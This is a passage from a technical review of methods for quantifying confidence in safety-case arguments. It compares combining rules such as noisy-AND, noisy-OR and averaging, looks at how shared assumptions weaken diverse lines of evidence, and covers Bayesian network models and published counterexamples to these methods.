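The order of the steps also matters. Reviewers first look for defeaters and resolve them, then check that the argument is sound, and only then calculate confidence. On the example with 20 subclaims, Bloomfield and Rushby answer that nobody could judge the weak subclaim true, so the argument would fail before anyone took an average.

The separation is reasonable for testing and static analysis. The program may be free of unreachable code even if the testing argument is flawed, so confidence in the parent claim can exceed confidence that both arguments are sound. But the separation doesn't justify averaging when the parent claim is that all the subclaims are true, because that claim can't be more probable than its weakest subclaim. The logical check removes the most extreme cases, but a reviewer might well accept subclaims at 90%, 85% and 80% as true, and their average of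 85% would still be higher than the probability of the weakest.

In their 2022 and 2024 work, Bloomfield and Rushby relied on the product and the sum of doubts, on the grounds that every claim in a sound safety case must be true. They no longer recommend either rule for general use, because both give very low figures for large arguments and largely leave out why the subclaims support the parent claim. They keep the product for sequences such as detection, revision and removal, and suggest using both rules to find weak subclaims that need further investigation.

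The new approach fits the calculation to the argument, but it also makes the assessor's choice of rule more important. If the assessor describes three subclaims as diverse lines of argument instead of necessary conditions, confidence rises from 0.612 to 0.997, assuming independence in both cases. No test result discussed so far raises confidence in an otherwise well-supported claim that much, so the reason for choosing a rule needs at least as much scrutiny as the evidence.

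### Noisy-AND and noisy-OR

Real subclaims are often neither strictly necessary nor fully sufficient. Two rules from Bayesian networks allow for this by giving each subclaim a link weight. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, write them as follows, where x is confidence in a subclaim, v is its link weight and k is a quantity called leakage:

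noisy-AND: (1 − k) × [1 − v₁(1 − x₁)] × … × [1 − vₙ(1 − xₙ)]

noisy-OR: 1 − (1 − k) × (1 − v₁x₁) × … × (1 − vₙxₙ)

In noisy-AND, a subclaim's link weight determines how far confidence in the parent claim falls if only that subclaim is false, and leakage is the doubt that remains if every subclaim is true. In noisy-OR, the link weight is how strongly a true subclaim supports the parent claim alone, and leakage is the confidence that remains if every subclaim is false. When every link weight is 1 and there is no leakage, noisy-AND multiplies the confidences in the subclaims to get confidence in the parent claim, and noisy-OR multiplies the doubts to get doubt in the parent claim.

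Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an algorithm supported by tests and a formal proof of correctness. They are 90% confident that engineers ran and recorded the tests properly, but no finite set of tests covers everything the algorithm might do, so the tests have a link weight of only 0.17. A valid proof would show that the algorithm is correct, so the proof has a link weight of 1, but no expert has fully checked it and confidence in it is 50%. Noisy-OR without leakage gives 1 − (1 − 0.17 × 0.90) × (1 − 0.50) = 57.7%. If the assessor had given the tests a link weight of 1, the result would have been 95%.

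The weights also show where further work would help. Ten more points of confidence in the proof add about 8.5 points to the result, while ten more in the test records add less than one.

Link weights can matter more than the choice between the two rules. Here are the results for subclaims at 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, with the same weight on each and no leakage:

| Link weight | Noisy-AND | Noisy-OR |
|---|---|---|
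| 1 | 0.612 | 0.997 |
| 0.5 | 0.791 | 0.810 |
| 1/3 | 0.857 | 0.632 |

Lower weights raise the noisy-AND result, because a false subclaim reduces confidence less, and lower the noisy-OR result, because a true subclaim adds less. At a weight of 0.5 the two rules nearly agree, and at one third noisy-AND gives the higher result. That result also exceeds the confidence in the weakest subclaim, which would be wrong for a parent claim that needs all three to be true. At this weight, noisy-AND would give the parent claim 30% confidence even if all three subclaims were certainly false.

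A weight of one third could easily arise by default. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate that an argument with about 350 claims and items of evidence would require 971 decisions if an assessor set everything by hand. They suppose that software could cut this to 480 by supplying defaults for four steps in five. The default link weights would be shared equally among the subclaims, so each of three subclaims would get one third. In noisy-AND, this seemingly neutral default makes each subclaim less necessary as the number of subclaims grows.

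The name "noisy-AND" can also refer to different formulas. In *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015) use noisy-OR for alternative arguments, which support a claim independently, and their own version of noisy-AND for complementary arguments, all of which the claim needs. They designed this version after running simulations, choosing a formula that followed the trends they wanted. In it, low link weights also reduce confidence in the inference as a whole. For two subclaims at 0.90 and 0.80 with link weights of 0.5, it gives 0.425, while the formula from Hobbs and colleagues gives 0.855 without leakage. Readers therefore can't reproduce a result if the report names only the rule and the weights.

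### The effect of one sideclaim

Bloomfield and Rushby first combine the subclaims and then multiply the result by confidence in the sideclaim. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that there is no unreachable code and static analysis gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts gives 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. The sideclaim is that the two methods are sufficiently diverse and independent, and 90% confidence in it lowers the result to 0.995 × 0.90, or about 89.5%. Doubt rises from 0.5% to more than 10%, and no improvement in testing or static analysis could bring confidence above 90%.

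This is less than the 95% from testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby take the result to mean that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low, but part of the fall comes from multiplying, which treats confidence as zero if the sideclaim is false, even though the test results would still be there. If testing alone would still justify 95% confidence in that case, the overall figure is 0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 99.05%.

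Multiplying makes more sense for a sideclaim such as "the list of hazards is complete", because a missing hazard may well make the system unsafe. Graydon and Holloway tested this kind of sideclaim on a Bayesian network method that Xingyu Zhao and three co-authors published in 2012. When they changed confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. With 90% confidence in the combined subclaims, Bloomfield and Rushby's rule gives 89.9% and 0.009% instead. The old method barely reacts when the basis of the argument disappears, so here the more sensitive rule is clearly better. (A figure of 0.009% is still only a lower limit, since a system can be safe even if its hazard list is incomplete.)

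The choice of combining rule also matters less when the sideclaim is doubtful. If the three original subclaims have a sideclaim with 90% confidence, the sum of doubts gives a confidence of 0.495 and the product of doubts gives 0.897. The highest doubt is then about five times the lowest, instead of 150 times, because most of the doubt under the more favourable rules now comes from the sideclaim.

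## How the number and depth of claims change the result

A rule for combining confidence that works for three subclaims can give a surprising figure for thirty. If the subclaims are independent and a parent claim needs all of them, each new one multiplies confidence by a number below 1, so confidence falls. If any one of them is enough, each new one multiplies doubt by a number below 1, so confidence rises. Safety cases are large enough for both effects to matter. Diemert found an average of 144 claims and 110 items of evidence in six published arguments, including one for a protection system at CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

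The table shows overall confidence when the top-level claim needs every item and the items are independent:

| Items | 90% confidence in each | 99% in each | 99.9% in each | Needed in each for 90% overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 99.5% | 97.9% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 110 | 0.001% | 33% | 90% | 99.9% |

If a conclusion depends on every one of several independent claims, each held with 90% confidence, overall confidence falls below 50% once there are seven claims. If any one claim is enough to support the conclusion, two independent claims at 90% give 99% confidence, and 20 at only 10% each give 88%.

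Real arguments mix the two kinds of step, which can magnify small differences in the evidence. Suppose either of two lines of argument is enough to support a claim, and each line needs two subclaims. Three levels of this pattern rest on 64 independent items of evidence. If confidence in each item is 65%, confidence in the top-level claim is 73%, but if it is 58%, confidence in the top-level claim is only 48%. Each level raises confidence if the items start above about 61.8% and lowers it if they start below that.

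Adding a layer that only restates a claim does not change a product, because it multiplies confidence by 1. Extra layers lower confidence when every step adds its own doubt. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate noisy-AND with a leakage of 0.1, or 10% doubt per step. Five such steps in a row give 59% confidence from perfect evidence. If the five steps only spell out an inference that the assessor previously judged as a single step at 90%, each should get about 97.9%, which keeps their product at 90%.

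### Diemert's tests with one to five branches

Diemert tested how much the size of an argument affects several methods. In the breadth tests, one parent claim rested on one to five items of evidence. In the depth tests, a chain of claims grew from one level to five, and each new level added one more item. All items in a test had the same value of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9.

The comparison covered noisy-AND and noisy-OR, as used in a Bayesian network method by Hobbs and Lloyd, and a method by Idmessaoud and colleagues based on Dempster–Shafer theory, which separates a lack of evidence from evidence against a claim. It also covered Diemert's own method, Certus, which expresses belief in words such as "very high". Diemert ran the two numerical methods once with full weight on every item and once with the weight shared equally. These are the results for five branches:

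| Rule | Items at 0.1 | Items at 0.5 | Items at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-AND, full weight | 0.00001 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| Noisy-OR, full weight | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.99999 |
| Noisy-AND, equal shares | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Noisy-OR, equal shares | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.63 |

At full weight, an argument with five levels gives the same figures as one with five branches, because both contain five items and the rule multiplies the same five numbers. These tests therefore measure the effect of adding evidence rather than the effect of depth.

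Sharing the weight equally makes noisy-AND look stable at 0.9, but the same setting almost quadruples confidence when the items are at 0.1.

At full weight, two of the Dempster–Shafer rules match noisy-AND and noisy-OR exactly. A third rule gives two numbers, one for how far the belief leans towards the claim and one for how much belief the evidence justifies at all. With five items at 0.5, the first number stays at 0.50 while the second falls from 1 to 0.06. The effect of size appears only in the second number, so quoting only the first hides it.

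Certus has three built-in rules, which take the minimum, the maximum or an average. Their results did not change with depth or breadth, and Diemert concludes that the rules carry the strength of the evidence faithfully up to the top-level claim. But the test could hardly have shown a change, because it used identical values, and the minimum, maximum and average of identical values are all that same value.

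When items have unequal values, the Certus average depends on the argument's layout. Take three items, two "certain" and one "uncertain". If the uncertain item is combined with a certain one first, Diemert's published table gives "high", and adding the other certain item gives "very high". Combining the two certain items first gives "certain", and adding the uncertain one then gives only "high". Items added near the top of the argument have more influence on the average. A product doesn't depend on layout, since the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

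Diemert recommends using the minimum confidence among the subclaims where every subclaim must be true. But if the confidence levels stand for probabilities, the minimum is only the upper Fréchet bound, which is the highest possible probability that all the subclaims are true. For 20 independent subclaims at 90% each, the minimum is 90%, while the product is 12%.

Diemert acknowledges that real arguments rarely have equal values throughout, that other weights might reduce the effects, and that the tests leave out defeaters, but still expects similar rises and falls with unequal values. The noisy-AND and noisy-OR formulas support this expectation.

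### When a rise or fall is justified

Diemert regards these changes as a problem because the top-level figure can end up far from the values given to the evidence, although each step looks reasonable on its own. But the evidence can justify a much lower top-level figure. If a system must control five hazards and has an independent 90% chance of controlling each one, the right confidence that it controls all five is about 59%.

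The weak point is the assumption that the subclaims are independent, which matters more as their number grows. For five necessary subclaims at 90% each, the true figure for the whole argument can lie anywhere between 50% and 90%, depending on how far the doubts overlap. For 20, it can lie anywhere between 0% and 90%, and multiplying the 20 figures gives 12%, which is only one possibility in that range.

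The rise under noisy-OR is harder to defend. Suppose an assessor is 50% confident in a claim before seeing any evidence, and would still be 50% confident after seeing any one of five independent lines of argument. By Bayes' theorem, each line has a likelihood ratio of 1, so all five together leave confidence at 50%. Noisy-OR gives 97%. That figure would make sense if 0.5 were instead each line's independent chance of being a conclusive proof, as with the unchecked formal proof that Hobbs and colleagues describe.

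The two meanings differ even more at 0.1, which Diemert treats as equivalent to "very opposed" to the claim. If five independent items would each lower confidence from 50% to 10%, together they lower it to about 0.002%. Noisy-OR instead gives 41%, because it counts evidence against the claim as partial support for it. Before using such a rule, an assessor needs to know whether a low figure means weak support or opposition.

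### NASA's study of twelve methods

Diemert's breadth tests resemble an earlier check by two NASA researchers. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve methods described in fifteen papers. Five of the methods used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related ideas, and one used weighted averages.

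Most of the papers supported their method with a worked example that gave a plausible result. Only two of the twelve methods had any empirical backing, one from an experiment with 31 students and the other from a survey of 21 safety experts. Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each example, then changed the argument or the evidence and looked for an implausible result. They kept each paper's rules and weights where they could, so that nobody could blame the result on misuse of the method.

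They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve methods. The other three may also have counterexamples, because two had no example they could reproduce and the third's example was not suited to making variants. In six methods, strong evidence for some claims could hide missing or contrary evidence elsewhere. Three methods gave substantially different results depending on how the analyst divided up the hazards, and three had flaws specific to them.

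A counterexample shows that a method can fail, but not how often. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect method might still be accurate in most cases, but they want its supporters to demonstrate this with controlled experiments or historical studies. Until then, they see no plausible justification for relying on any of these methods when deciding whether to put a critical system into service.

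### Nineteen hazards or one

Their clearest example of the effect of layout uses a method by Ayoub, Chang, Sokolsky and Lee. The method gives each claim three numbers that add up to 1: sufficiency (the degree to which the evidence is enough to support the claim), insufficiency and uncertainty. For an argument over hazards, it averages each number across the hazards, and the published example weights them equally.

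In Graydon and Holloway's variant, a system has 21 hazards:

- Formal verification shows that the system eliminates hazards 1 to 19, with a sufficiency of 0.8 for each.
- The proof for hazard 20 is invalid because someone entered its premises incorrectly, so its sufficiency is 0.05.
- Fault analysis and testing show that hazard 21 is rare enough, with a sufficiency of 0.815.

The average sufficiency is (19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765. Graydon and Holloway then describe the system states behind hazards 1 to 19 as one broad hazard, still with a sufficiency of 0.8. They report that sufficiency falls to 0.079 and the argument goes from acceptable to unacceptable, although the system and the evidence have not changed.

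The 0.079 is wrong because the sum for the three remaining hazards was divided by 21 instead of 3. The method's formula gives (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 3 = 0.555, so the correct change is from 0.555 to 0.765. The correction also affects the verdict, because Ayoub and colleagues reject an argument when its uncertainty is very high compared with its sufficiency. The reported uncertainty was 0.868, but the correct value is 0.075, so both versions would pass that test.

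A shift of 21 percentage points without any new evidence is still a serious flaw. It happens because the invalid proof makes up a third of the average in one layout and a twenty-first in the other. Splitting the badly supported hazard into 19, instead of splitting the well-supported ones, would lower the average to 0.12. An analyst could therefore get anything from 0.12 to 0.77 for the same system by choosing which hazards to split.

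This wouldn't happen if the 19 narrow hazards shared the weight of the broad one, because the result would then be 0.555 in both layouts. Graydon and Holloway note that the papers they reviewed give no guidance on choosing weights, and that every example that assigns weights to hazards makes them equal. But even a stable 0.555 is far too high for the claim that the system controls all its hazards, since belief in that claim can't exceed the 0.05 for hazard 20.

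Multiplying confidence figures tends to have the opposite effect, as Graydon and Holloway show with a method by Cyra and Górski. In their example, the assessor is sure that the system controls four of 20 hazards, has "very high confidence" for 13 and "high confidence" for three. The method gives "very low confidence" that the system is safe. It gives the same result when the assessor is sure about 19 hazards and has almost no support for the last.

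Graydon and Holloway find it implausible that small doubts about each hazard should become a large doubt about the system. Whether it is implausible depends on the probabilities assigned to the confidence ratings. If "very high" means 99% and "high" means 95%, the product for 16 independent hazards is 75%. If they mean 80% and 60%, it is about 1%. Confidence should fall in both cases, but the ratings alone don't determine how far. A separate problem is that different cases can get the same total, which doesn't show whether the doubt is spread over all 16 hazards or concentrated in one that needs urgent work.

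### What should happen when a claim is split

Dividing an argument differently also changes the result in Graydon and Holloway's averaging example, where two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Splitting the first into ten subclaims, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Splitting it into 100 raises the average to 94.6%, and the 50% subclaim then barely affects it. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that a tenth of a test campaign deserves less confidence than the whole.

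This is true of a test campaign, but a split can produce other kinds of parts, and confidence in them can move the other way. If the original claim was that the system controls a broad hazard, the parts might be claims about ten narrower hazards. The original claim implies each of them, so none can be less probable than the original. The table shows coherent figures for three kinds of split, meaning figures that agree with 95% confidence in the original subclaim:

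| What the ten parts are | Coherent confidence in each part | Equal average with the 50% subclaim |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower claims that must all be true, and are independent | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| Separate groups of cases, of which one will arise | 95% on average | 90.9% |
| Independent tenths of the evidence, with 50% confidence beforehand | 57.3% | 56.6% |

None of the averages is 72.5%, so although the reply is right that confidence in the parts may need to change, changing it doesn't correct an average with equal weights. For narrower claims, coherent figures make the distortion worse. The solution is to combine the ten parts first, using the rule that fits them: a product for the narrower claims, a weighted average for the groups of cases and Bayes' theorem for the evidence. Each rule gives back 95%, and averaging that with the 50% subclaim gives 72.5%.

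With a suitable rule, coherent inputs remove the artefact completely. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in a claim and splits it into four independent parts that must all be true. Confidence in each part should then be about 97.4%, because 0.974⁴ ≈ 0.9. If the assessor gives each part 90% instead, confidence in the whole claim falls to 65.6%, and doubt rises from 10% to 34.4%. Diemert obtained the same result for four branches at 0.9.

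The fall to 65.6% doesn't show which judgement was wrong. The assessor may have copied 90% from the whole claim to its parts without thinking. Or the assessor may have examined each part properly and found 10% doubt in all four. In that case, splitting the claim revealed that the original 90% was too high, and 65.6% is the better figure.

The Fréchet bounds can be used to check a confidence figure without assuming independence. If four necessary parts of an argument each have 10% doubt, doubt in the whole is between 10% and 40%. If a revised argument gives a figure outside these limits, at least one of the inputs or the rule for combining them is wrong.

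### Whether assessors can supply coherent figures

Few assessors are likely to distinguish 90% from 97.4% by judgement alone, let alone 97.4% for each of four parts from 97.9% for each of five. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to get consistent and accurate confidence levels from experts. Some methods use scales too coarse to express the difference. In a method by Denney, Pai and Habli, one of the twelve in the NASA study, "very high" covers everything from 80% to 100%, so an assessor would have to give the same answer for the whole claim at 90% as for each of its four parts at 97.4%. Cyra and Górski's scale has no level between "with very high confidence" and "for sure".

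A more realistic method is to judge the whole claim first and then divide its doubt among the parts. If the whole claim has 10% doubt, each of four parts gets 2.5%, and adding these doubts gives 90% confidence in the whole, whether or not the parts are independent. The equal split is only a starting point. A reviewer can check whether 2.5% is believable for each part and move doubt towards the parts with weaker evidence. If one part alone deserves 15% doubt, the original 90% confidence in the whole is too high.

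Graydon and Holloway propose testing the whole process by having several people each write an acceptable safety argument for the same system, then comparing the confidence figures. Large differences would mean that the method is too sensitive to ordinary variation in how people write arguments. Diemert's tests don't show whether the method has this problem, because they vary the size of invented arguments and give every item the same value.

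Giving each part of a claim the same 90% confidence as the whole is coherent when the only doubt is one that would defeat every part at once. Suppose engineers use the same theorem prover to verify that a system eliminates four hazards, and their only doubt is a 10% chance that a fault in the prover makes all four proofs worthless and leaves all four hazards in place. They should then be 90% confident that the system eliminates any given hazard and 90% confident that it eliminates all four, because multiplying the four figures would count the same doubt four times.

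## Shared assumptions between lines of argument

When a parent claim needs every subclaim, a doubt the subclaims share lowers confidence in the parent less than separate doubts would, as with the four proofs from one theorem prover. But when separate lines of argument support the same claim, a shared doubt lowers confidence more. A second line is useful because it may hold when the first fails, and a shared weakness makes both fail together.

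Engineers have relied on such pairs of arguments for decades. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) reports that the safety case for Sizewell B's protection software used two lines of argument. A British defence standard suggested one line based on logical proof and another based on statistical testing. In other cases, two teams separately analyse the same evidence.

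### How a 1% flaw outweighs a second line

Suppose testing leaves 5% doubt about a claim, and formal verification, a mathematical check that the program matches its specification, also leaves 5%. If the two doubts are independent, the joint doubt is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, a twentieth of the doubt left by either line of argument on its own.

Now suppose that both lines rely on the same specification, which has a 1% chance of being wrong, and that neither line supports the claim if it is. Each line still has 5% doubt overall, so its doubt when the specification is right must be (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.99 = 4.04%. Joint doubt is then:

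0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404² = 1.16%

The chance that both lines fail is more than four times what it would be if they were independent. Doubt about the specification makes up only a fifth of the doubt in each line, but it accounts for 86% of the chance that both fail. If one line fails, the other has a 23% chance of failing too, compared with 5% if the lines were independent.

The table shows joint doubt for other values, always with 5% doubt in each line:

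| Chance that the shared assumption is false | Two lines | Three lines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.34% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 1.16% | 1.01% |
| 2% | 2.09% | 2.00% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |

Joint doubt can't fall below the chance that the shared assumption is false. With a 1% flaw, a third line of argument removes only 0.15 points of doubt, so checking the specification would be a better use of the money. (The calculation treats the claim as false whenever every line fails. A system may be safe anyway, so these figures are on the cautious side.)

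If nobody knows how the doubts overlap, two lines of argument with 5% doubt each could leave between 0 and 5% doubt overall. Weaker lines leave a wider range. In the earlier example, two lines with 49% confidence each could give between 49% and 98% confidence overall.

### Why different methods can fail together

Bloomfield and Littlewood separate doubt about the evidence from doubt about the assumptions behind it. In one example, a line of statistical testing gives 90% confidence if its assumptions are true, and there is a 10% chance that they are false. If false assumptions leave no support for the claim, confidence is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. A second line of the same strength raises this to 89.1% if there is a 1% chance that both sets of assumptions are false, and to 85.5% if the chance is 5%. If the chance is 10%, the two sets are always false together, so the second line adds nothing.

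(The published derivation requires that the two sets are never both true, which is impossible if each is true with 90% probability. The same figures follow if two sound lines count for no more than one.)

More testing of the same kind cannot remove doubt about the assumptions. Bloomfield and Littlewood think it unreasonable to treat the assumptions of different lines of argument as independent. If engineers discover that their tests don't represent real use, they have probably misunderstood the system's surroundings, and the specification may contain the same misunderstanding. A test and a proof can therefore fail together even though they use different techniques. Developers can try to choose assumptions that are unlikely to be false together, but Bloomfield and Littlewood expect that each line would then need more evidence.

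Machine learning adds other shared sources of error. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, point out that several performance measures often depend on the same dataset or model. Their method has one formula for combining independent evidence and another for dependent evidence, but they leave a systematic treatment of dependence to future work. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes a similar problem with layers of protection, where using several alignment techniques is no safer than using one if they all fail under the same conditions. Barrett and colleagues suggest that anyone claiming extra confidence from two sources should argue explicitly that the sources rely on sufficiently different mechanisms.

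### Testing and formal verification in one network

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) built a Bayesian network for an argument that combines testing with formal verification to support the claim that a system's probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 1,000. The network has six variables: the specification, the test oracle, the system's failure probability, the test results, the verification result and the decision to accept the claim.

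The test results depend on the system and the oracle, both of which are affected by the specification. The verification result depends on the system and the specification itself. An error in the specification can therefore affect both lines of argument. Such an error also affected both the software and its tests in the earlier network, which Bloomfield and Rushby adapted from this one.

Littlewood and Wright make several simplifying assumptions:

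- Test demands are independent and represent real use.
- A correct oracle detects every failure, and an incorrect one detects none.
- Every system passes verification against an incorrect specification.
- Against a correct specification, verification can still reject a perfect system or accept a flawed one, with probabilities that the assessor supplies.
- High failure probabilities are more likely if the specification is incorrect.

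The analysis covers only the case in which testing produces no failures and verification succeeds. Even then, the remaining doubt depends heavily on how doubts about the specification and the oracle are related. In one example, the specification has a 20% chance of being incorrect, the system handles 4,602 demands without a failure, and verification against a correct specification makes no mistakes. If the oracle is certain to be correct even when the specification is incorrect, the remaining doubt is 0.022%. If the oracle is certain to be incorrect whenever the specification is, the doubt is 9.8%, more than 400 times as much.

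A second line of argument often reduces doubt, but usually by less than it would if the two lines were independent. In an example where specification errors and oracle errors are more likely to occur together, verification alone leaves 12% doubt and testing alone leaves 7.4%. Using both leaves 6.2%, whereas multiplying the two doubts would give 0.9%.

Littlewood and Wright report a much larger gain in another example, where each line leaves about 12% doubt and the two together leave 4.5%. They describe the association between specification and oracle errors as positive here too, but their inputs make it negative. The oracle has a 71% chance of being correct if the specification is incorrect, but only 38% if the specification is correct. That would be odd, because testers usually derive the oracle from the specification. If we change only the association and keep the overall chances of specification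 and oracle error the same, the joint doubt becomes 6.9% with no association and 9.1% with an equally strong positive one. More than half of the reported gain therefore depends on an unlikely association.

### When favourable evidence lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also searched numerically for inputs under which good results would reduce confidence, and found these cases. Each row uses different inputs:

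| New evidence | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| 17,921 demands without a failure | 99.58% | 66.80% |
| Successful verification | 99.97% | 77.06% |
| Successful verification, after 10,006 demands without a failure | 99.96% | 96.71% |

In the testing example, the assessor expects a system built from a correct specification to fail about once in 2,500 demands. That rate meets the claim but implies about seven failures in 17,921 demands. With a correct oracle, such a system has only about a 0.7% chance of completing the run without a failure, whereas an incorrect oracle would report no failures every time.

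The clean run therefore raises the probability that the oracle is incorrect from 0.6% to 47%. An incorrect oracle usually goes with an incorrect specification in this example, so the probability of an incorrect specification rises from 0.4% to 33%. A system built from an incorrect specification almost certainly misses the limit, which is why confidence falls. With the same inputs, doubt grows with the length of the run, from about 0.6% after 1,000 demands to 33% after 17,921.

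The verification example works similarly. The assessor thinks that almost every system has a flaw and that verification against a correct specification almost always finds it. A system would pass less than once in 1,000 attempts if the specification were correct, but would always pass if it were incorrect. A pass is therefore strong evidence that the specification is incorrect.

The last row shows how one line of argument can weaken another, even though each raises confidence when used alone. Verification alone raises the assessor's confidence from 80% to 96.6% because it rules out many badly flawed systems. Testing alone also rules them out, raising confidence to 99.96%. After testing, verification has little left to rule out, but a pass still raises the probability of an incorrect specification from 0.04% to 3.7%. Doubt about the claim rises almost ninetyfold, from 0.04% to 3.3%.

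*Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) describes the same effect with a simpler example. A laboratory tests whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy, which are equally likely beforehand. The test gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. The pot also has a 1% chance of being contaminated, and the test then indicates Britain 90% of the time wherever the pot came from. Five consecutive results for Britain give 95.4% confidence that the pot is British, but twenty give only 62%. With an error rate of 30%, twenty matching results are so unlikely that contamination becomes a serious explanation.

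An assessor should therefore estimate the chance of a shared flaw after seeing the evidence. The 1% chance of an incorrect specification in the first example has to be an estimate of this kind. If it was made before seeing the evidence, a series of surprisingly good results could raise it well above 1%.

Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether such cases arise when real experts judge real systems. Some inputs in the last example seem implausible to them, including near certainty that the specification is correct. The effect is also strengthened by their assumption that an incorrect specification lets every system pass, although they expect the effect to persist if this assumption is relaxed somewhat. They found no case in which adding successful testing to successful verification lowered confidence. In their model, successful testing can never lower confidence in a claim that the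 system never fails.

These examples show that a fall in confidence after favorable evidence isn't necessarily a mistake, but not that extra evidence is often harmful. To check whether a fall is justified, the assessor can write down before the test how often a good system would produce the expected result and how often a broken test would produce it.

### Finding shared factors in a tree diagram

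In a tree diagram, each item of evidence supports a claim in one branch, so the diagram has no way to show that a person, tool or assumption affects several branches. Hobbs and colleagues began looking for a remedy after engineers found that test equipment used for an already issued safety case had been out of calibration. Every test that used the equipment was in doubt, wherever it appeared in the argument.

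Changing one item of evidence at a time can miss a shared assumption. Suppose two lines of argument each give 95% confidence, and the combining rule multiplies their doubts. Removing either line lowers confidence only from 99.75% to 95%, so neither seems critical. But if both lines depend on the same equipment, a single calibration error can invalidate both.

Hobbs and colleagues attach extra information to each item of evidence:

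- who produced it and who approved it
- the serial numbers of the equipment used
- when the author submitted it and when the reviewer approved it
- whether the reviewer checked the contents or only the process
- how long and how formal the document is

A program searches this information for warning signs, such as a document nobody approved or a reviewer who approved many reports in a short time. It then lowers confidence in every item that shares the suspect factor and recalculates confidence in the top-level claim.

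They tried the method on an invented but realistic safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims and 42 items of evidence. The program flagged the approval of a 29-page verification report as too fast, because the reviewer, Jane Green, had approved it 2 hours and 52 minutes after it was submitted. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports. Casting doubt on all of these approvals reduced confidence in the top-level claim by 67.68%.

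The method works with ratios, so this means confidence fell to about a third of its earlier value. That drop comes from a what-if calculation and is not an estimate of how good the safety case is. If there is a 5% chance that the doubt about the approvals is justified, the average reduction is only about 3.4%. The size of the fall also depends on how far the program lowered confidence in each report, which Hobbs and colleagues don't state. The warning could easily be a false alarm, because nearly three hours allows about six minutes per page. It is useful because it gives the company a reason to have someone else check the reports.

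Entering the information by hand was tedious, although a company could take most of it from its document system. The list of possible shared factors is endless, particularly if it includes suppliers and their suppliers. Hobbs and colleagues point out that reviewers can also defeat the check by leaving a report unread for two days before approving it.

Some shared factors don't appear in document records. Barrett and colleagues note that the same team, budget and research insights may support monitoring incidents, revising the safety case and removing a model from service. A tree diagram shows these as three separate subclaims. The argument needs all three to hold, so shared strengths and weaknesses could make it succeed more often than it would if they were independent. But a budget cut could weaken all three at once.

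### When to build a Bayesian network

An assessor can handle a single shared assumption without a network by calculating confidence once with the assumption true and once with it false, then weighting each result by the probability of that case, as in the example that gave 1.16%. A network becomes useful when several shared factors affect each other, or when the evidence for a claim also changes the probability of a shared factor. Both conditions apply to testing and verification, because a clean test run also affects how much the assessor should trust the oracle.

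Bloomfield and Rushby recommend simpler combining rules as the default and a Bayesian network for steps whose subclaims have complex dependencies. They suggest that drawing the network should show whether a step has such dependencies. Researchers could also develop a theory for a particular combination of evidence, for example by establishing which faults a certain kind of testing detects and which of the remaining faults static analysis would find. Assessors could then rely on that theory instead of judging the overlap again in each safety case.

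Bloomfield and Rushby argue that software cannot derive such a network from the argument alone, because the argument doesn't contain the dependencies. Someone who understands the system has to add them. They criticize a method by Denney, Pai and Habli that generates a network automatically, with an arrow from each claim to its parent. The result has the same structure as the tree, so it is as complex as a Bayesian network without its main benefit. The noisy-AND and noisy-OR method by Hobbs and Lloyd has a similar limit. As Diemert and Weber describe it, all its settings apply within a single step, so none connects separate branches.

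Littlewood and Wright reached the same conclusion from their own network. They could obtain a model of testing alone or verification alone by removing part of the network, but there was no standard way to join two such models. To join them, someone had to decide how the specification, oracle and system were related.

The annotations of Hobbs and colleagues partly address the objection, because they let a program find every test that used the same equipment and suggest a connection between them. The program can't determine how likely the equipment is to be faulty or how many of the tests a fault would invalidate. It would also miss a misunderstanding shared by two teams that have no documents, tools or reviewers in common.

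Adding the dependencies by hand makes the model harder to specify and check. Littlewood and Wright needed 12 numerical inputs for their six variables, even after simplifying the problem. Some of the results surprised them even though they had analysed the formulas directly. With a larger network, an assessor who only enters numbers into a program could easily miss that a result depends on an implausible relationship, such as an oracle that is more reliable when its specification is wrong.

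## Missing and conflicting evidence

In most of the problem cases so far, the confidence figure changes too much. A figure can also barely change when someone discovers that a proof is worthless or that a dangerous failure keeps happening. This may be the more dangerous fault, because people are unlikely to investigate a figure that looks normal.

### One bad hazard among many

In Graydon and Holloway's example with 21 hazards, the safety claim had a sufficiency of 0.765 despite the invalid proof for hazard 20. A valid proof would have raised it only slightly, to 0.801.

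In another variant, all the proofs are valid, but operational history shows hazard 21 occurring far more often than its claim allows. Sufficiency drops from 0.815 to 0.326 for that hazard and to 0.777 for the safety claim. The safety claim's figure is an average in which each of the 21 hazards has equal weight, so evidence about a single hazard can lower it by at most about 0.04. With 100 hazards, the limit would be less than 0.01.

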